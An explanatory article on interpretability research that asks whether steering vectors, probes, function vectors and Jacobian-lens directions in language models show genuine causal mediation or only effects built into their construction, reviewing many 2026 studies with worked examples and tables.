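# Whether steering vectors from linear interpretability methods are causal beyond their construction

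## What does it mean for a steering vector to be causal beyond its construction?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state, while the model runs, to change what it writes. With the right vector, a chat model will refuse requests it normally accepts or switch to a different style, without retraining. Most steering vectors come from linear methods, in which researchers average a model's internal states over sets of prompts, fit a linear classifier to those states, or take derivatives of the output with respect to them.

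A steering vector is causal beyond its construction if adding it to a model has effects that the vector's definition doesn't already guarantee. Adding a vector is an intervention, which is the ordinary way to test what causes what, and when steering works, the vector may pick out something the model itself relies on. But some vectors push the output a certain way by definition, so a steering experiment that checks for that effect could hardly have failed. When a vector does have further effects, we still have to ask how much they reveal about how the model works. This matters to anyone who audits a model by looking at its internal states, because showing that a direction makes the model talk about deception when added is a much weaker finding than showing that the model is using that direction to plan a deception.

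### Directions inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position a transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, since each layer adds to what is already there and does not wipe it. With h for the vector at one position, a layer does roughly this:

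h (after) = h (before) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at the current position. After the last layer, the model multiplies h by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

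The correct completion of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is 8. A person would get there by thinking of a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to the *jacobian lens* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing the insides of models, the open model Qwen answers the same riddle correctly without writing out any reasoning. If the model also gets there by way of "spider", that concept must be somewhere in the residual stream, because everything that one layer passes to the next goes through it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda makes this argument in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) and adds that the concept is probably represented there as a direction.

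That second step rests on the linear representation hypothesis. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the length of h along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts behaviour accordingly. The survey finds decent support that some concepts work this way and substantial evidence that not all do. A direction is therefore a candidate for a concept, and experiments are needed to test whether it is a good one.

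Researchers mostly run three kinds of experiment on a direction v. Steering by addition replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation subtracts from h the part that lies along v. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, researchers can record the residual stream while the model reads about the animal that spins webs, paste it into a run about the animal that makes honey, and see whether the model's answer for the number of legs moves from 6 towards 8. They can copy a whole layer's activation or only the part that lies along one direction.

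### When success is only arithmetic

The cleanest example of a guaranteed effect is at the very end of the network. Let w be the row of the unembedding that belongs to the token "spider". Ignoring a rescaling step that most models apply first, the logit of "spider" is the inner product w·h. Use w itself as a steering vector, and the new logit is

w·(h + αw) = w·h + α‖w‖²

The "spider" logit rises by α times the squared length of w, whatever the prompt and whatever the model has learned about spiders. The same would happen in a network with random weights, so finding that the model says "spider" more often after this intervention only confirms the arithmetic.

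At earlier layers, a steering vector's effect on the output is less certain because many nonlinear layers follow, but the vector's definition can still build in that effect. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives each token a direction at each layer based on how much that direction raises the token's logit on average over many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the lens, acknowledges that some link between these vectors and what the model says holds "by construction", and treats their link to unspoken reasoning steps as the less obvious finding. Vectors that researchers optimise directly for a target output also affect that output by construction, at least on the prompts used for optimisation.

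A difference-of-means vector is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, such as prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. This construction guarantees only that adding the vector to the second average gives the first. It doesn't guarantee any change in the model's output, so if adding the vector makes the model refuse, that is a finding about the model. Barez and colleagues count such a result as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, since adding one vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway the researchers hadn't considered.

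### Four claims about one vector

"This vector is causal" can mean at least four things. The examples below use a vector defined as the direction that raises the logit of "spider" and test it on the legs prompt.

1. The guaranteed effect occurs. Researchers add the vector and the model becomes more likely to write "spider".
2. The vector also changes outputs that its definition does not mention. Researchers exchange "spider" for "ant" inside the model, and the answer goes from 8 to 6.
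3. The unaltered model uses the direction to reach its answer. With nobody interfering, the model works out "spider", writes it along this direction, and later layers read it there to arrive at 8. This is mediation: the prompt acts on the answer through the direction.
4. The direction does this more than other directions that carry the same information. A second "spider" vector, made by averaging activations over prompts about spiders, has less effect when researchers exchange it in the same way.

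The names used from here on are guaranteed effect, further effect, mediation and privilege.

A further effect is informative because the vector's construction doesn't guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues report that swapping in the "ant" vector changes the answer from 8 to 6, although the vector's definition doesn't involve numerals. But if the "ant" vector happens to point slightly towards "6", swapping it in raises the logit of "6" directly, and the change is a guaranteed effect rather than evidence of reasoning. Nanda raises a subtler alternative with the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and reach Paris without first identifying France. Swapping the France vector would then change the capital even though the model never did the two steps in sequence. These explanations differ on the layers at which each swap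 should work, so researchers can test them, and Nanda thinks the tests count against both.

Even a clean further effect doesn't establish mediation, which would require the model to use the representation when it answers normally. The effect shows that later layers respond when someone writes "ant" into the residual stream. A model could have a lookup from animals to leg counts but not use it here, because "spins webs" appeared near "eight legs" so often in training that the model links the two directly. The swap would then activate the unused lookup and change the answer to 6, even though the lookup played no part in the original answer.

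Two tests can separate these cases. The first runs the webs prompt with the amounts of "spider" and "bee" in the residual stream set to their values from the honey run. Any movement towards 6 is influence that travels through those directions. The second runs the honey prompt with the two amounts held at their values from the webs run, so any movement towards 6 must have travelled by another route. If the directions carry the whole computation, the first test gives 6 and the second gives 8. If the model goes straight from webs to eight, the second test still gives 6. Real models may well fall in between, in which case the result is the size of each effect.

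### Sufficiency and necessity

This literature relies heavily on two older terms, "necessary" and "sufficient". Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network's activations are replaced with those from a reference run that lacks the relevant information. They score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. For example, if a model gives "8" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 after researchers remove "spider" (invented numbers), necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Sufficiency is the ratio of performance when only the component keeps its natural activations to normal performance.

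Their test of sufficiency is much stricter than that of most steering experiments, which leave the network intact, add a vector, and observe that the output shifts. People also call this sufficiency, but it means only that the added vector was enough to change the output given everything else the model was doing. The "ant" swap depends on the rest of the network identifying the question as one about legs, so there is no reason to expect the "ant" direction alone to produce a 6.

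Tests of necessity can also mislead. Networks often compute the same thing along several pathways, so the model may still answer 8 after researchers ablate a direction it was using. The test can also wrongly suggest that a direction is necessary, because removing it may damage the model generally and make it fail the question about legs along with everything else. Barez and colleagues therefore also ask for specificity, the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the combined effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablating "spider" also stops the model from naming the capital of Italy, losing the answer 8 is poor evidence that the model used a representation of spiders to produce it.

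Showing that a steering vector is privileged requires comparing it with other directions that carry information about the same behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, the standard way of steering with difference-of-means vectors, against three other kinds of control: random directions of equal size, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors moved held-out behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the particular direction and not from the size of the push. But none of the controls was built to carry information about the behaviour, so the comparison cannot show that this direction matters more than another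 that does. The paper states that its result does not make the direction a unique representation. Gurnee and colleagues likewise note that, in their first experiments, a direction outside their set that encoded the same concept might have driven the model's reports equally well.

### A handle or a variable

The most systematic case for keeping these claims apart is *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026), a position paper that uses a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which is whether A goes with B. The next is intervention, which is whether changing A changes B. The top rung is counterfactual, which is whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next.

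Their running example is refusal. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then the intervention works under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that anyone has found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new kind of jailbreak.

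Steering is on the middle rung of Pearl's causal ladder, intervention. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, it establishes a control handle, meaning that the distribution of outputs varies with the steering strength α. The claim that the model *represents* honesty, or has a refusal variable, is stronger. It requires the vector to correspond to an internal causal variable through which the model computes its output. A vector can control outputs very well while mixing several concepts or working through a shortcut that the model does not normally take, and other vectors might have worked equally well.

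*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that function vectors, a kind of steering vector that stands for a task, had a strong effect beyond their construction but acted mostly outside the subspace where the model's state had been found. The paper studies models on a task that moves from one state to the next. Editing the stored state within a small subspace, which the paper calls a register, changed the next state as intended 80% of the time. Steering the same models with function vectors produced the target next state 64.3% of the time on held-out examples. Although the two interventions had roughly similar effects on outputs, the steering update was 2.19 times as large as the matching edit to the register, and only 5.7% to 13.4% of its energy fell within the register.

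Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers overreach. Of 186 claims from 50 papers, they rated 53.5% as using language that a reader could take as stronger than the evidence, or 47.0% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overreach. Language models did most of the rating and agreed with one another only moderately, so the result is best read as "about half". The ratings also reflect how a claim might strike a reader, and many of the papers may have qualified their claims later in the text.

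Joshi and colleagues' top rung, counterfactuals, is harder to apply to a neural network than they make it sound. In medicine, nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day, so counterfactuals there need a model of everything unobserved. But researchers can run a transformer twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time. Joshi and colleagues reply that the rerun supplies only the change, and that a counterfactual also needs a structural model specifying what stays fixed. For the legs prompt, though, the rerun does seem to settle the narrow question of whether the model would still have produced 8 with a different amount of the "spider" direction. It doesn't settle whether that amount is the model's record of which animal the question is about. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide, which seems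 fair.

On their account, stability and reuse would turn a handle into a variable. The direction should keep working on prompts unlike those it came from, it should be specific to a limited part of the activation space, and interventions on it should combine sensibly with the model's other computations. In the example of the animal that spins webs, the same "spider" vector should affect the model's answer to a question about the animal's diet but not to one about France. If researchers replace "spider" with "bee" and "legs" with "wings" in the same run, the model should answer 4, the number of wings a bee has.

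## What have causal tests of ordinary steering vectors shown?

Vectors made from averages or classifiers have less of their effect built in than a vector defined by the logit it raises, so a successful experiment with them should be stronger evidence that they are causal beyond their construction. Tests from 2026 partly support this. But some of the vectors happened to promote particular output tokens, and others worked only at tens of times the size of the change the model makes by itself.

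### How researchers make the common vectors

The simplest difference-of-means vector comes from a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, in three chat models, changing only the source of the activations substantially changed steering success. The strongest vectors came from token positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour. Whether the source text already contained the behaviour did not explain the results.

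A linear probe is a classifier with weights w, trained so that w·h is high when a concept is present in the activation h and low when it is absent. A good score on new examples shows that the concept can be decoded from h, but not that adding w to h will change the model's behavior.

A toy example shows how a probe and a difference of means can give different directions. Suppose the first coordinate of h holds the concept plus some noise, and the second holds the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so the probe direction is (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), because the noise averages out and only the first coordinate changes with the concept. Steering with the probe therefore also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

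Function vectors come from in-context learning, where a prompt gives a few worked examples, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", and the model continues the pattern. The attention part of each layer consists of parallel units called heads, which copy information between token positions. Researchers scramble the examples so that the pattern disappears, paste in each head's average output from intact prompts, and note which heads restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs. Because researchers pick the heads for their effect on the answer, the vector has some effect by construction, at least on prompts like those used to pick the heads.

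A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild activations accurately from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. This training doesn't give any direction a known effect, or even a meaning, so researchers usually have a language model label the directions afterwards.

Researchers can instead use gradient descent to adjust a vector until it makes the desired responses likely, but that vector need not resemble anything the model does on its own.

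### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It scored each method on detecting a concept in new text and on steering. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for how well the response includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is.

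| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder direction chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector optimised for steering | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe matched the difference of means at detection but scored less than half as much at steering. Choosing autoencoder directions by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but not steering. The vector optimised for steering scored lowest, but its guarantee covers only the training responses. The harmonic mean also gives a low score to a vector that forces the concept in but stops the answer from making sense, so a vector can have a large effect and still score low.

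Part of this ranking is out of date. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that learned steering vectors now compete with prompting and fine-tuning on recent benchmarks. Sparse autoencoders have gained less, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) still finds no clear advantage for them in comparable settings. These benchmarks only rank methods by how well they control a model.

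Other studies also found a gap between detecting and steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this gap to a 2023 method for making models more truthful, in which the difference of class means clearly beat the direction learned by a logistic-regression probe. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe that classified with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

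Probes are also a poor guide to where to steer. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each model component carries the difference between two contrasting long responses, such as one in verse and one in prose, then steered the components with the highest estimates. Across three behaviours and three models, this worked better than choosing attention heads by probe when only a few heads were steered. This is fair evidence about how to choose where to steer, though the result is partly expected because the components were chosen for their estimated effect.

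### When the vector stands for a letter

A difference-of-means vector can have a guaranteed effect that nobody intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found such an effect using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in social situations as taboo, normal or expected. They posed the items as multiple-choice questions, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and built vectors from activations just before the answer. Then they kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

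A vector that moves the model's judgement towards "expected" should still do so when a different letter stands for that word. Instead, the vectors mostly kept favouring the old letters. With the original letters, steering raised the target answer over its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, averaged over three contrasts. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the old letters still gained 3.00, while the intended meanings lost 0.33. The old letters gained more than the meanings under all five reassignments, although the meanings still gained 2.18 in the mildest one, which swapped only B and C. When X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3 replaced A, B and C, a vector that had favoured C favoured Z or 3, wherever that option appeared on the page.

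Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the vector responsible. They took derivatives of the letter logits with respect to the activation, the same kind of calculation that the Jacobian lens uses, and found at most 16 directions to which those logits were most sensitive. The part of the vector in the subspace spanned by these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. An experimenter who scored the vector with the original letters would have reported control over social judgements, although the vector mostly controlled which letter the model chose.

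The vectors followed meaning more than letters on Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of social judgements. They followed letters more overall on a test of logical inference between sentences, though in one of the four models they followed meaning more. Layer choice may explain some of the difference between Social Chemistry and NormBank, because the researchers steered at middle layers for Social Chemistry and about three quarters of the way up for NormBank, and letter-following appeared mainly at later layers.

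Billa tested whether the logit lens can predict when steering works. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer activation, and Billa measured how often this gives the correct next token. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers and five models, a concept's best logit-lens accuracy predicted how well difference-of-means steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Some of this correlation is a floor effect, since steering never works for concepts that the lens never decodes. Among concepts above the floor, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in two larger ones.

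His explanation applies the arithmetic of the unembedding to earlier layers. Adding a vector makes a token more likely roughly to the extent that the vector, read through the unembedding, already points at that token. Steering a Gemma model from "London" to "Paris" worked at layer 22 of 26 and had no effect at layer 13. Where this account holds, successful steering is little evidence about the layers in between, because the vector is mostly raising a word's score directly. One exception was odd and even numbers, where the lens was moderately accurate but the vector didn't point at the word "odd", and steering failed.

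A vector can also shift the output a lot, but away from the intended concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits a direction's first-order effect into three factors. Its measure of one factor, capacity, closely predicted how far interventions shifted the output distribution in tests with 50 concepts. Whether the shift favours the intended concept also depends on the other two factors.

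### Do function vectors survive a change of question?

The objection that a steering vector just makes a particular word more likely applies less to function vectors, since the vector for "give the opposite" has to produce a different word for each question. However, function vectors depend heavily on the format of the examples they were extracted from.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and singular to plural, in four models of up to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, as open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to vectors from multiple-choice prompts.

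In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then gave the word "salty". Without steering, the model leaned towards the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The antonym vector from English questions raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French questions instead raised the probability of the first pieces of French words. The one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with a bracket.

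Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads by a second criterion, whether their outputs grouped prompts by relation regardless of format. The vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points across the three formats. In the four models, the top 20 heads by this criterion shared only one, none, four and one heads with the top 20 by the first. So the models contain a representation of "antonym" that doesn't depend on the format, but it affects the answer less, and it had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The most abstract representation of a task seems to be largely separate from the one that drives the answer.

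Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, appears to contradict this. He tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task, and the 4,032 transfers from one wording to another mostly worked. In the base Llama model, the antonym vector scored 0.738 on the wording it came from and 0.744 on other wordings, and the largest drop for any task was 0.176. But his wordings were all short English prompts that asked for the answer itself rather than a lettered option. His vectors were also differences of means between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, without selection of heads. I think the two studies are compatible, and that changing the form of the answer harms transfer much more than rewording the question does.

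<br>

Nadaf's main claim is that steering can succeed even when the logit lens can't decode the answer at any layer. Of 72 combinations of task and model, both steering and decoding worked in 58, only steering in ten and only decoding in three. The most striking case is naming capital cities in the base Llama model, where steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880, although the logit lens ranked the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of questions. Nadaf concludes that function vectors act through parts of the residual stream that the unembedding doesn't show.

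The size of that gap may be misleading. The lens reached its 5.6% at layer 32, the last layer, where its readout is essentially the model's own next-token prediction. After steering, the lens's highest value on the same task was only 7.8%, even though the model now answered most of the questions correctly. The two measures probably differ because the steering score counts the right answer as a string within a short continuation, while the lens score requires one particular token to come next. The ten cases may therefore reflect Nadaf's scoring more than a hidden channel.

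A simpler result from the same study seems more reliable. Even vectors with over 90% steering accuracy gave incoherent tokens when Nadaf passed them through the unembedding. One vector also works for dozens of different answers. Together, these findings are good evidence of a further effect, because later layers must be combining the vector with the question.

Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while Billa's worked best mostly in the last part of the network. This is probably because they steered towards different things. A vector for "Paris" can act on the logits directly, so it works best near the output, whereas a vector for "name the capital" must be added early enough for later layers to look up the capital. Neither study tested both kinds of vector in the same model, so this explanation is still a guess.

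### Steering at the model's own scale

If a function vector works by putting the model into the state it naturally reaches on a task, copying that state into another run should also work. The vector should also work when scaled to the size of the natural change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests both predictions in a Qwen model that turns verbs into the past tense and a Llama model that translates English into Spanish.

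All runs start from prompts with scrambled examples. The researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the intact prompt, at an early layer and every layer after it, and set the resulting gain in the right answer to 1. On this scale, replacing the activation at the early layer alone gave 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. The function vector gave 0.544 in Qwen and 0.824 in Llama, but it was 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. Scaled down to natural length, it gave 0.007 and 0.017.

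The researchers also tried other directions at the same length, to check whether any push of that size would have worked. Two of these came from the natural difference between intact and scrambled prompts. This makes the experiment a rare test of privilege, which requires a vector to beat others that carry information about the same task. The function vector easily beat the other directions in Llama, where none of them exceeded 0.085, but it lost in Qwen. There, both natural differences and even the function vector for another task scored between 0.612 and 0.665, and only a random direction did clearly worse, at 0.175.

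Two more tests count against the idea that the vector installs a lasting task state. When the researchers added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not yet produced a change that could persist without the vector. When they reassigned the output labels, part of the steering effect stayed with the old label, much as in Gao's experiments.

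I wouldn't conclude from this that the models have no natural task state. The experiment covers one task and one layer in each model, both chosen because steering worked well there, and it edits only the last token. Most of the network comes after layer 7 or 8, and those later layers can read the scrambled examples again and overwrite what the researchers pasted in. The paper acknowledges that the state may be elsewhere or may form later. For these two cases, the result does rule out that the vector works by restoring the activation the model would have had at that point.

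The same paper reports a more positive result for models fine-tuned to write out the running state of a puzzle. These models hold the state in a small "register", which the researchers edited using a difference of means restricted to 16 dimensions. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. They also pasted in a state from a real run in which a different continuation had followed. The model applied the current move to the pasted state 80% of the time and followed the old continuation 20%. Edits of the same kind in random subspaces worked about 2% of the time. A difference-of-means vector can evidently write a value that the model then uses in its computation.

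Those models had special training, but *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in ordinary models. In one prompt, for example, a conference runs from January to March, and the model has to name the month that is equally long after May. To answer July, it must work out the two-month gap, which isn't given in the prompt.

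The researchers ran every combination of the three months and averaged the activations in different ways to separate the part that depends jointly on the first two months. In the middle layers, this part was organised by the gap between those two months. Removing it around layers 15 to 17 of a 32-layer Llama model sharply reduced accuracy, and removing it at layer 15 also prevented a later representation of the answer from forming. The parts that depended on the other two pairs of months were organised just as neatly, but removing them made hardly any difference, so a neat geometric structure doesn't show that the model uses it.

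Arora and colleagues steered the model by replacing the average vector for the actual gap with the average vector for a different gap. When the new gap was four months longer, the model's preference shifted towards the month four places later. This happened at α = 1, where the change equals the natural difference between the two averages. Vectors from prompts about hours of the day also worked in the prompts about months. These results are the best evidence I know of against the view that steering only works when the change is unnaturally large. They also suggest why the function vectors may have needed such large changes, since Arora and colleagues knew which quantity the model needed and intervened at the layers where the last token carried it.

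### Which claims each vector has earned

In a case study of refusal, Cheng and colleagues traced a steering vector's effect from the layer where it was added through to the model's output. The effect travels mainly through what attention heads carry from one position to another, and only slightly through where they attend. Freezing every attention pattern at its unsteered value reduced steering performance by only 8.83%. Vectors made in three different ways pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. This counts against privilege, since several directions can work through largely the same circuits. It leaves mediation open, because the circuits were traced in a steered model.

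The table sets the vectors against the four claims, with the guaranteed effect in its first column.

| Vector | Guaranteed | Further effect | Mediation | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | No effect on output | Yes, but some vectors mostly push output tokens | Good evidence for the month gap and the register | Not shown |
| Linear probe | Decodability only | Weak | Not shown | Evidence against |
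| Function vector | Some effect on prompts like those used to pick heads | Yes, within a format | Not shown | In one of two models |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | Reconstruction only | Modest | Not shown | Not shown |
| Optimised vector | Effect on training responses | Varies | Not shown | Not shown |

The mediation entry in the top row applies to two experiments, not to difference-of-means vectors in general. In both, the researchers knew what intermediate value a correct computation needs, so they could predict a specific new answer and check it. Nobody has an equivalent prediction for "honesty" or "refusal". For concepts like these, the evidence supports at most a further effect, and Gao's results show that even this claim requires testing the vector with answers in a different form from the ones used to produce it.

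## How are Jacobian-based vectors computed, and what does the definition guarantee?

A Jacobian-based vector is computed from derivatives of the model's later states, unlike a difference of means or a probe, so its definition guarantees part of its effect on the output. The size of that part depends on the details of the calculation.

### From one derivative to a lens

Let h be the residual stream at a middle layer and token position t while a model reads some prompt. If researchers add a small vector δ to h, the later layers carry the change forward, and the final-layer vector moves at position t and at every later position t′. For a small δ this movement is close to linear:

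change in h_final at t′ ≈ K δ

K is the Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the residual stream. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes as entry j of the middle-layer vector changes.

K is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. To isolate the disposition, the paper averages:

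J = mean of K over source positions t, target positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts

The result is one matrix per layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompts were 128-token sequences from text that resembles pretraining data.

Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, can compute J one row at a time. Researchers pick one entry of the final vector, sum it over all positions, and differentiate the sum with respect to every activation at the earlier layer. A transformer's state at one position can only affect that position and later ones, so the gradient at position t sums the effects on t and all later positions. They repeat this for each entry of the final vector and average over positions and prompts. The pseudocode for this procedure sums over the affected positions, while the formula takes a mean. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two differ only by a constant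 factor, which doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and then treat the result as if it were the final layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm is the rescaling before the unembedding W_U, and softmax converts the result into probabilities. The formula replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix, and its output is a ranked list of tokens.

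The J-lens vectors are the rows of W_U J. If w is the unembedding row for "spider", then the J-lens vector for "spider" at this layer is

v = Jᵀw

and v·h equals w·(J h), which is the lens's score for "spider" before the rescaling. Every token in the vocabulary gets a direction of this kind at every layer.

Variants of this computation gave fairly similar results overall. On Sonnet 4.5, the default target is the layer before the last, because including the final block sometimes added noise to the readouts. A change to h can alter both where later attention heads attend and what they copy. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant that holds the attention patterns fixed, and ablating its vectors sometimes had a larger effect on the output.

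The choice of text affects what "on average" means. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the same method on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and skips the first 16 positions. Far fewer passages may be enough in practice. But an average over short passages of general text may not describe the middle of a long transcript of an agent writing code, which is often what an auditor wants to read.

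### What the average leaves out

A residual stream with only two entries shows what averaging can do. Suppose there are two contexts, with these Jacobians:

context A: diag(1, 2)
context B: diag(1, −2)

In both contexts, the first entry of h passes through to the final layer unchanged. The second entry doubles in both, and its sign also flips in context B. If the token's unembedding row is w = (1, 1), the direction that most raises the token's logit is proportional to (1, 2) in context A and to (1, −2) in context B. The mean Jacobian is diag(1, 0), so the J-lens vector is (1, 0).

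Adding 0.1 to the first entry raises the logit by 0.1 in both contexts. Adding 0.1 to the second entry raises it by 0.2 in A and lowers it by 0.2 in B. The second entry has twice as large an effect in each context, but its effects cancel in the average. The lens readout loses the same information. For h = (1, 3), it gives a score of 1 in both contexts, while each context's own Jacobian gives 7 in A and −5 in B.

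A real model could easily have an axis like this. For example, a direction that records whether a statement is true would make "yes" more likely after "Is this right?" and less likely after "Is this wrong?". If both questions were equally common, the direction would have no average effect on "yes", and the J-lens vector for "yes" would not capture it even if the model used it for every answer.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write, "An average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." They compared the singular values of mean and individual Jacobians in four open models. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its main directions, and those of the means differed visibly from those of the individual matrices. Averaging preserves directions that act the same way in most contexts, and they base their theory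 of the lens on this.

One possible fix is to average over more similar contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with signed weights. If contexts A and B landed in different clusters, the token would get two vectors, (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the second components would not cancel in the averaging. This clustering helps only if contexts that use a direction differently also have different activations.

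### Other ways to get from a middle layer to a word

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at a middle layer as at the last one. This is reasonable near the output, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and few additions remain, but it tends to fail in earlier layers. On one riddle, where the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on a scale where 100 is the output) it returns fragments such as "vah".

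For each layer, the tuned lens uses a matrix and a constant vector, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On the Mars riddle, it shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, which predicts the answer well but is a poor account of the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the fitted matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

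In tests on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found those concepts more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the tuned lens is trained to do.

Fitting and differentiating can give the same matrix under special conditions. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, consider the function f that takes a middle-layer activation to the average of the final-layer states from that position onwards. The best linear fit to f by least squares has the slope

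Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, this slope equals the mean Jacobian. For other distributions, the two can differ. For example, for a scalar h, the function f(h) = h³ has derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean derivative and the fitted slope are both 3. If h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the mean derivative is 1 and the fitted slope is 0.6.

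Ostrow and colleagues object that activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. That seems a good reason not to treat the J-lens as the best linear prediction of the model's output. Yan and colleagues found that the errors of their approximation were largest in the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' report that J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

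The two calculations also differ in that a fitted slope describes which final states tend to accompany an activation, while a mean Jacobian describes how the final state would move if the activation changed. For example, if a middle-layer direction always accompanies the word "red" but no later layer uses it, a fit may give that direction a large weight even though its true derivative is zero.

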